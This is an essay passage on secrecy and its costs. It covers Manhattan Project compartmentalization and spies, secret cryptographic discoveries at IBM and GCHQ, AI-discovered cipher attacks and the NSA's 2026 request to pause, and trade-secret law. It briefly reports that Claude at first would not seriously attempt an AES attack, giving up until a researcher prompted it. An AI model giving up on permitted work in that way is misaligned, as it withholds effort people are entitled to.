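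Groves wanted the need-to-know rule to apply inside the new laboratory too. Hans Bethe, who headed its theoretical division, suggested a weekly colloquium where staff would discuss technical problems across subjects, and Oppenheimer started it in May 1943. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard, and Oppenheimer replied that it could improve security because people who understood the work would better understand the need for secrecy. Groves allowed it for the sake of morale and unity, but he forbade any discussion of work at other laboratories or of production schedules. In June Oppenheimer wrote a policy on sharing information, seeking a compromise between Groves's rule and the open exchange most of his scientists preferred.

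In return for free discussion inside the laboratory, the staff at Los Alamos accepted tight controls on contact with the outside. They lived behind guarded fences and left their letters unsealed for the censor. These controls had gaps. Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, recalls in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that workmen had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking to the gate. He went out through the gate and back in through the hole several times, until the sergeant on duty noticed that he kept leaving through the gate without coming back through it.

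### What compartments cost the scientists

Edward Condon, an experienced industrial research director whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943 after about a month. He expected the compartmentalization rules to prevent effective contact with the rest of the project, and told Oppenheimer that they meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He also found the rules depressing and thought he would be more useful to the war effort back at Westinghouse. He gave these reasons at the time, so they are good evidence of why he left, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules delayed the bomb, because he had hardly begun work. His departure was a lasting loss, however, because Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

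Some of the project's leaders had similar worries. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, suggested exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, thought in June 1943 that the proposed rules for exchange with Chicago might prove too strict. Within weeks of the rules' introduction, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were troubled by poor contact with the other sites. These men were trying to make the system work and were writing during the project, so their complaints deserve more weight than memoirs by people who had always disliked the system. None of them estimated how much time the project was losing to compartmentalization.

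Feynman recalled leading a computing group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy different bomb designs would release. The Army had picked its members, bright young men with engineering ability, from high schools around the country, and had told them nothing about what the numbers meant. The group had finished three problems in the nine months before Feynman took over. After Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the purpose of the work, the group finished nine problems in three months. Feynman attributed this ninefold increase in speed entirely to telling them what the work was for.

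His own account suggests several other causes. The previous leader, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, so the group also gained an attentive manager. It also began to run two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours, which increased total output without making any one problem faster. If the group had earlier run one problem at a time, this alone could explain a two- or threefold gain, leaving a factor of 3 to 4.5 for better management, practice and knowing the purpose. But the causes are hard to separate, because people who understood the work may have been more likely to think of such methods.

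A later episode is better evidence that understanding mattered. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had to complete one calculation in about a month. When an error entered a deck of cards, the operators normally went back and repeated the work. They noticed that an error affected only neighbouring cards in each cycle, so they kept the full deck of 50 running while they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error, then used the small deck to correct the full one. Operators who did not know what the calculation represented would have found this method much harder to invent. An engineer at a frontier lab who runs a training method without knowing how it works may face a similar difficulty when something goes wrong.

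Feynman also recalls a visit to Chicago, where he asked each group to explain its problems so that he could prepare for Los Alamos. One group had spent three months on a calculation, which they solved in half an hour after he suggested another approach. An outsider can help in any laboratory, but compartmentalization makes such visits rarer.

Frankel's case gives Groves some support, because knowing the purpose of the work did not keep Frankel on task. He had designed the calculating system, yet he spent his time making the machines print tables of arctangents that the laboratory already had.

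### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Los Alamos depended on Oak Ridge for uranium-235, but most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the material was for, and even the senior staff did not know how a bomb worked. The staff there kept measuring the uranium's purity incorrectly, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see their work, but the Army at first refused to let him because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

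When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium-235 in the same way. Army officials had considered the danger of a chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, as graphite does in a reactor. Feynman estimated that in water, a hundredth as much material could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

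Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. Segrè had noticed only one lot of uranium boxes there, but Feynman found boxes stored on both sides of the same wall. The remedies were simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The Oak Ridge engineers then formed groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

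Feynman's claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up may be exaggerated. He told the story long afterwards, he was an entertainer whose stories usually flatter him, and he heard about Segrè's visit second-hand. The physics is sound, though, even if he misremembered the events.

A need-to-know rule works only if somebody knows what each person needs. The officers who decided that the Oak Ridge staff did not need to know neutron physics did not understand it well enough to see the danger. The staff could not ask for information they did not know existed, and the physicists who had it did not know how the plant handled its solutions. Segrè discovered the problem only because he was visiting the plant for another reason.

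### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy in 1939, but he had always wanted trusted laboratories to share everything with one another, and he became one of the harshest critics of compartmentalization. After the war he told a congressional committee that it had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We did not put two and two together," he said, because the two twos were in different compartments. He claimed that without this mistake America could have had the bomb 18 months earlier, around the beginning of 1944.

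The mistake Szilard described must largely predate Groves. By the autumn of 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had already concluded that a bomb was virtually certain with sufficient effort. Goldberg gives other reasons for the slow start. The committee's first two reports that year neglected engineering, and influential advisers doubted that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, then set the question aside for several months. Compartments may have contributed, but Szilard offered no way to separate their effect from that of the other causes.

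He was at least right to look early in the project for delays caused by compartmentalization. The Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium-235 the project had separated by then, so an earlier decision to build the factories could have made that bomb ready sooner. Faster calculations at Los Alamos in 1944 would have helped much less.

James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, was more balanced in September 1945. He said that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be", but that the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. This concession makes him more credible than Szilard, although he didn't quantify the losses either. Statistical studies of wartime secrecy are a better guide to the overall harm than such testimony.

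### What the investigators counted

The Army completed a secret history of the project's security in December 1945, and the US Department of Energy released it in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes its main figures. Since September 1943, investigators had examined more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and taken corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent. An employee who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

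Dividing 1,500 by the size of the workforce would not give a leak rate, because the figure counts what investigators noticed and pursued, including false alarms. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The 1,200 violations are not all leaks either, since mishandling a document is a violation even if no outsider sees it. The count also depends on how many people are looking, and the project greatly expanded its security staff in 1944. A spy who hands over the design of the bomb unnoticed does not appear in the count, although a careless remark in a bar does. A frontier lab that tallies its own security incidents would have the same difficulty estimating its leak rate.

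The worst press leak happened in March 1944, when a columnist for the *Cleveland Press* returned from a holiday in New Mexico and described a mysterious guarded city at Los Alamos. He named Oppenheimer as its head and reported rumours of huge explosions. He also repeated gossip that mechanics there had to pass each piece of work on to someone else before finishing it. Wellerstein points out that this description of compartmentalization was itself a clue to the site's importance. The censors stopped *Time* from following up the story, and Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Germany and Japan apparently drew no conclusions from the article, and Wellerstein concludes that the project's secrecy owed a good deal to luck.

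Locks were another weakness. Feynman found that he could pull papers out of the bottom of a padlocked cabinet by tilting it backwards. After the war he opened nine cabinets with better locks, which belonged to a colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann. De Hoffmann had grown tired of walking to the laboratory's guarded vault and had copied every document in it for his own office. All nine cabinets had the same combination, 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

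### The spies who succeeded

The Army's history claimed that its investigators' diligence had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of project information", according to a *New York Times* summary that Batvinis (2014) reprinted in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*. The claim was wrong, because Los Alamos staff had by then given the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb.

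Investigators had known since early 1943 that Soviet agents were trying to penetrate the project, and had some success against them. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, they identified employees who were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul. The laboratory dismissed these employees, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent obtained considerable technical information before the FBI discovered him in April 1944. One dismissed employee, a reserve officer, took highly classified papers to a military posting in northern Canada, where security officers had them confiscated from his baggage.

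These cases may have made the investigators overconfident, since catching some spies made it easy to assume that they were catching most of them. The history counted about 100 suspected espionage cases, which the *New York Times* summary reported as 100 confirmed ones. Yet Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force tapped phones and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. He describes the spies there as volunteers who did more or less their normal jobs while also working for the Soviet Union.

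Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team and joined the theoretical division, where he worked with Bethe, Teller and Feynman. He worked on implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. He gave a courier sketches of Fat Man, the implosion bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Los Alamos National Laboratory judges that his information was almost certainly the most useful that any of its spies supplied, and that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had helped to develop it. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his spying from June 1945, but *Spies*, a page of the laboratory's own history, says he started earlier, in Britain. His colleagues did not suspect him.

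Theodore Hall, a physicist, was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, would have seen pieces of the bomb more than the theory behind it. In 2019, declassified records revealed a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, as Gibson (2025) recounts in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*. George Koval, a Soviet agent serving in the US Army, worked outside Los Alamos as a radiation safety officer, first at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. Safety work gave him a reason to move around a site where most employees saw only their own part. Someone has to look across compartments to find hazards like the one Segrè noticed, but anyone given that access could be a spy, as Koval was.

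In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to Fat Man.

### Whether stricter compartments would have stopped Fuchs

Need-to-know rules could not have kept the implosion design from Fuchs, because he needed it for his work. After Fuchs was arrested in 1950, David Lilienthal, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs "was not on the edge of things, he was in the middle". Closing the colloquium might have limited what Fuchs learned about his colleagues' problems, but he could still have given away his own calculations.

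The barriers between sites may have done more good. Fuchs seems to have known little about how the project produced plutonium, which was handled at Chicago and at the Hanford reactors in Washington State. Groves's ban on discussing other laboratories' work would be expected to have this effect, although a theorist working on implosion had little reason to study plutonium production anyway. The barriers were also incomplete, since in 1944 a Berkeley scientist told Soviet officials about reactors, which were mainly Chicago's responsibility.

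To protect the implosion design from someone like Fuchs, Groves would have had to split the theoretical work so finely that no ordinary member of the division understood the whole. That could have severely harmed the project. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory discovered that its simpler method, firing one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. Implosion was the only known alternative, and the project had already committed more than $500 million to making plutonium. Los Alamos reorganised around implosion within two weeks. Theorists there also made progress by arguing with each other, which they could not have done if each had known only a fragment of the problem. Bethe sought out Feynman, then a very junior colleague, because he wanted someone to attack his ideas.

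Better vetting might have caught Fuchs with less disruption to the project. He had been a Communist student in Germany, and Groves had insisted that Britain clear its scientists before sending them. But according to the Nuclear Museum, officers of MI5, the British security service, had only one day to review his case, and some were deeply concerned. A longer inquiry could have kept him out, though it would have meant some delay and the loss of one capable physicist.

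A strict political test would also have excluded Oppenheimer, who had given money to Communist-supported causes and had Communist friends and relatives. In June 1943, an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". The two men's records looked similar in some respects, and Groves had no reliable way to tell which of them would betray the project.

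In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overruled it, arguing that the project might do better to take in possible security risks and place them under an oath of secrecy and observation. Many physicists already knew enough to speculate about a bomb, and those outside the project had made no promise to keep quiet. This reasoning applies to a researcher who already knows a secret or is likely to work it out, but it applies much less well to Fuchs, because joining the project gave him far more to reveal and nobody watching him at Los Alamos noticed that he was revealing it.

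## Secret code-breaking methods, from IBM to the AI labs of 2026

Secrets in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, can be much smaller than the Manhattan Project's, which filled factories and filing cabinets. In the early 1970s, researchers at IBM and at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, discovered algorithms, and a good mathematician could have memorised any of them. Both organisations kept their discoveries secret, and outsiders later found the same methods with no known leak. The gaps between these discoveries therefore show how long a small secret can last before someone independently rediscovers it.

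### How differential cryptanalysis works

IBM's researchers knew a secret way of attacking ciphers while they were designing one. The US government adopted their cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified data, and banks came to rely on it. DES scrambles each block of 64 bits (zeros and ones) in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key, then replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed lookup tables called S-boxes.

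In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker obtains encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then follows the difference between the two messages through the cipher, rather than the messages themselves. This helps because mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same.

Only the S-boxes make the difference hard to predict, and they do so unevenly. In the first S-box of DES, one input difference produces the same output difference in 16 of 64 cases, compared with 4 if the output differences were evenly distributed.

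An attacker can chain the most likely steps together. The best pattern for DES repeats every two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. Six repetitions cover most of the cipher, with a probability of 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion. Given enough pairs, a few will follow the predicted path almost to the end. The attacker can then use those pairs to test guesses about the key, because a wrong guess usually won't produce the expected difference.

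### What IBM kept quiet

Don Coppersmith, a member of the DES team, told the story in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994. The team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of its rules was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. The 16 cases out of 64 above count each pair in both orders, so they amount to eight pairs, which is exactly the limit.

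IBM published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, IBM concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, rediscovered the technique and presented it publicly in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had found it. By 1992 they could attack the full DES with about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. At eight bytes each, those messages total more than 10¹⁵ bytes, far too much for a practical attack. They also found that small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker. The NSA seems to have known the technique before IBM did, so the secret probably lasted longer than 16 years, but the agency has given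 no date.

The secrecy protected the NSA's ability to use the attack on other people's ciphers, although no public record shows which ones it broke this way. DES users lost little, because the cipher already contained the defence. Designers elsewhere were worse off, because they didn't know to test their ciphers for the weakness before publishing them. In 1987 researchers at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published a fast cipher called FEAL, and differential attacks broke its early versions within a few years.

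The silence also made people trust DES less. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his colleagues found unexplained structure in the S-boxes and worried that somebody had planted a hidden weakness. A US Senate committee looked into the NSA's role and in 1978 cleared the agency of tampering, but the suspicion lasted until Biham and Shamir showed that the structure made DES stronger. The critics were right, however, that the key was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

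Coppersmith and his colleagues had to wait 20 years for public credit, and by then cryptographers associated the technique with Biham and Shamir.

### GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography

Older ciphers require both sides to share a secret key before they can communicate, which is a serious burden for an army with thousands of radios. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared secret key. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret the key that unlocks it.

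James Ellis of GCHQ thought of this in 1969. In *The Story of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987 and GCHQ released ten years later, he says he got the starting idea from a wartime report on telephone secrecy. The report described a scheme in which the recipient added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so the sender needed no secret. Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages and reported it internally in January 1970, but he had no practical method.

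Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973. He heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in one evening that November. The journalist Steven Levy recounts in *Crypto* (2001) that Cocks was at home, where security rules forbade him to write the solution down, so he had to remember it until the next day.

The method fits in a few lines. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, such as 5 and 7, and publishes only the product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can work out that the power that reverses this is 11. Dividing 18¹¹ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original number. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product with ordinary computers.

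In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman published this method and the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a slightly more general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

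| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Interval | Secret finders acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | about 16 years | 1994 |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1969 (Ellis) | 1976 | about 7 years | 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 | about 3½ years | 1997 |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 (Williamson) | 1976 | about 2 years | 1997 |

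GCHQ gained very little from keeping these methods secret. They ran slowly on the computers of the time, and the agency had not deployed them before outsiders published them. Levy reports that Ellis told Diffie in 1982 that the public researchers had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

GCHQ's mathematicians lost much of the credit for their discoveries. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ let Cocks describe the work in public. By then the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had held an American patent on RSA for 14 years, with Rivest, Shamir and Adleman as the named inventors. All three later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as did Diffie and Hellman. The physicists whose plutonium papers Gregory Breit's committee withheld waited five years for publication and were promised that the original dates would appear. The GCHQ mathematicians waited more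 than 20 years without such a promise.

The public lost at most a few years' use of the methods, and computers cheap enough to run them were still rare for much of that time. Secrecy may have delayed GCHQ itself more than the public. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a working method, whereas public researchers got from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA in less than a year. Cocks needed only an evening, so much of GCHQ's delay came from the time the problem took to reach someone with the right background. A problem is more likely to reach such a person quickly if more people can read about it.

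Four intervals from two organisations cannot give a reliable average. They probably understate how long such secrets last, because a method that no outsider has rediscovered may still be classified. But they come from a time when very few academics worked on cryptography. Outsiders rediscovered public-key methods sooner than IBM's attack partly because the spread of computer networks gave them a reason to look. Today far more people study the same mathematics, with help from AI models.

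### Attacks found by AI in July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives some idea of what rediscovery might now cost. Claude Mythos Preview found two new attacks, each using about $100,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is a post-quantum scheme, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature methods in use today if anyone builds one large enough. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. In about 60 hours, the model found a symmetry they had missed that reduces the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

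The other attack is on AES, the cipher that replaced DES. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it poses no threat to anyone because it works only on a version with seven rounds instead of ten, and the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages.

The researcher who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, so a rival with a comparable model could probably repeat such a discovery without hiring a specialist. The rival would still have to tell a real attack from a plausible mistake. Anyone can check the HAWK attack because it runs from start to finish, but two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack was correct.

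At first Claude would not seriously attempt AES because it considered improvement impossible. It made progress after a researcher pointed out that models gave up on the problem too easily and needed prompting. This suggests that just announcing that a weakness exists can help a rival by showing that the search is worth continuing. Georgii Flerov drew a similar conclusion from missing physics papers, but he still had to persuade a government to act, whereas a lab that hears such a hint can start searching the same day.

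### The undisclosed findings and the NSA's request

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

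Three days later Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected ciphers or say whether both had found the same weaknesses. If they had, one company would have rediscovered the other's findings within months, whereas GCHQ's secrets lasted for years.

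VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not broken internet encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that the matter had stayed secret since the summer and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The NSA had by then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, both companies and Google complied. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei is less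 sure that every lab paused, and the companies' joint statement mentions no pause.

The same Reuters sources described stricter rules that the NSA has shared with the companies. People doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry would need US security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

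### Who may see the findings

Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not say how many employees have access, who chooses them, or whether those who already knew the findings have had to stop working on the subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

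Some outsiders also have limited information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, as saying that he had received a briefing and could not share all the details. He still advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used family of public-key methods. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. None of this shows that Cloudflare or the British government knows the methods, since a company can replace a cipher without learning how to break it.

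Hints spread before the official announcements. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. The methods themselves appear to have stayed secret. As with the fission papers of 1940, it seems to have been much easier to hide how something worked than that something was going on.

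A list of people allowed to read a document leaves a gap when an AI model made the discovery, because an employee who is not on the list could ask the same model to find the weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A frontier lab may need a similar control for an algorithmic insight that its own research models could easily reproduce.

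Clearances would also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their work. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and lose access to them. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi nearly received the same treatment in 1940.

### Whether the research should slow down

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Turing Award winner, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people come to trust ciphers that survive attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter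 about containing discoveries, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

History supports a weaker version of this. IBM and the NSA kept a monopoly over a piece of mathematics for 16 years, so secrecy can delay discovery by others, but the delay has to be long enough to matter. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The 90-day figure refers to general ability, so it is only a crude guide to when a Chinese lab might find the same weaknesses.

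Replacing the vulnerable ciphers will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that US government agencies have until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. If the 90-day estimate is roughly right, secrecy will last for only a small part of that work. A pause also stops the labs from learning which other ciphers are weak, which defenders need to know before they choose replacements.

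There is a better case for keeping the methods secret while warning people to change their ciphers, which is roughly what the two companies have done. Defenders can act on the warning without knowing the methods, which an attacker still has to find. The warning has drawbacks, since bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December announcement. But Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also sped up their moves to newer encryption.

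### Why an efficiency gain is harder to disclose

People who break a cipher can tell those able to repair it, wait for the repair and then publish. The wait depends on how much there is to fix. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its results in June and published in late July, which was safe because nobody had deployed HAWK. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, records that on 16 November Anthropic shared other results, on the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, with several of the group's members. These results became public two weeks later. The new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer even against the smallest versions of the standards, so nothing needed repair and the wait was needed only for reviewers to understand the attack.

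CIRG also recommends designing systems so that their owners can quickly switch ciphers, which would shorten the time a break has to stay secret. But a new cipher cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are now storing encrypted messages to read later.

An efficiency gain has no comparable repair. If a frontier lab finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, it cannot warn a group of defenders who will make the method harmless by a certain date. Rivals who want to use the method would benefit most from hearing about it. Differential cryptanalysis was somewhat similar because it was a general method instead of a flaw in one cipher. IBM could strengthen DES against it but could not strengthen everyone else's ciphers without revealing the method. The secret had no set end date, and it lasted until Biham and Shamir discovered the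 method themselves and published it.

A lab that restricts knowledge of an efficiency gain therefore has to set its own date for reconsidering the restriction, and that date should reflect how soon others are likely to make the same discovery.

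## Trade secrets in industry and how fast they leak

Manufacturers also keep secrets with no set end date. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some last for decades, but protection ends once the information becomes generally known. Court cases and a few economic studies give some idea of how firms lose these secrets, how quickly, and how much the law helps.

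### What the law protects

The United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021) requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Methods, formulas and code can all qualify.

Most algorithmic insights would pass this test, since a recipe that halves the cost of training is worth more while rivals lack it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, adds that a novel combination of public information can qualify even if every part is generally known. A recipe like Magic's, which combines tens of changes, could therefore be a trade secret even if other researchers had already published each one. But an insight that is dangerous without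 being commercially useful might fail the test, because the test concerns profit.

In a criminal trade secret case, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, but they need not prove that it never got out. A frontier lab that let every visitor read its methods would risk losing legal protection, so access limits have legal value even when they fail to stop a particular leak.

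The legal term for stealing a trade secret is misappropriation. It includes acquiring the secret through theft, bribery, deception or espionage, or by persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. An employee who learned a method lawfully also commits misappropriation by revealing or using it in breach of such a duty. A company that hires the employee and uses the method is liable too if it knew or had reason to know where the method came from.

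The statute expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out a method from the finished product. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974), the US Supreme Court called these "fair and honest means". The law protects a trade secret only against people who cheat or break a confidence, partly because its owner publishes nothing. A patent holder can stop even an independent inventor, but has to publish the invention and loses the right after a fixed term. Under trade secret law, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir would have been free to use differential cryptanalysis even if IBM had objected.

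The 1974 judgment also counted accidental disclosure as a fair means of learning a trade secret, but current federal law is stricter. People who learn a secret by accident can be liable for using it if they know, or should know, that it is a trade secret and that they received it by mistake. This could apply to a researcher who uses a rival's training recipe from a misdirected email.

### The tools firms use

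*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes the advice that lawyers now give AI companies. New employees sign a confidentiality agreement and an agreement assigning their inventions to the company. They can access only the data, code and systems their role requires. The company watches valuable employees more closely if they sell their shares, interview elsewhere or hint at resigning. When employees leave, the company collects their devices, checks the security logs and has them swear to an exit statement. Their next employer should ask them to certify that they have brought nothing confidential with them.

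These measures protect files much better than ideas, because a company can recover a laptop at an exit interview but not a method the employee remembers. The agreements matter mainly because they create a duty of secrecy that a court can later enforce.

A non-compete clause deals more directly with what employees remember, by barring them from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Most US states enforce such clauses if they are reasonable in duration and geographical area, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to Californian employment law. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relied on a non-compete when it sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president. TSMC said it was highly likely that he had leaked secrets to Intel, but the clause also let it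 challenge his move there.

Some courts will delay an employee's move to a competitor even without a non-compete. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's database. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and left to join Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete, according to Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005). PepsiCo did not have to show that he had taken anything. It argued that he knew its prices and marketing plans for 1995 and could not avoid relying on them when making similar decisions for Quaker. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure’s Place in Trade Secret Analysis* quotes PepsiCo comparing itself to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team "playbook in hand".

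In December 1994 a district court barred Redmond from the new job through May 1995 and permanently forbade him to use or reveal PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court agreed. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a former employer can win by showing that the new job will inevitably lead the employee to rely on its secrets. Taking a similar job at a competitor isn't enough by itself, but Redmond had also misled PepsiCo about his plans, which counted against him. PepsiCo's secret plans would lose much of their value during 1995, so a bar of less than six months suited them. A court could likewise base the length of a bar on how long an algorithmic insight would stay valuable, if it could estimate that.

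### Why California is different

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where they can use neither non-competes nor the inevitable disclosure doctrine. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. Littler, an employment law firm, traces the rule to the nineteenth century. Since January 2024, the section has expressly covered non-competes in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored".

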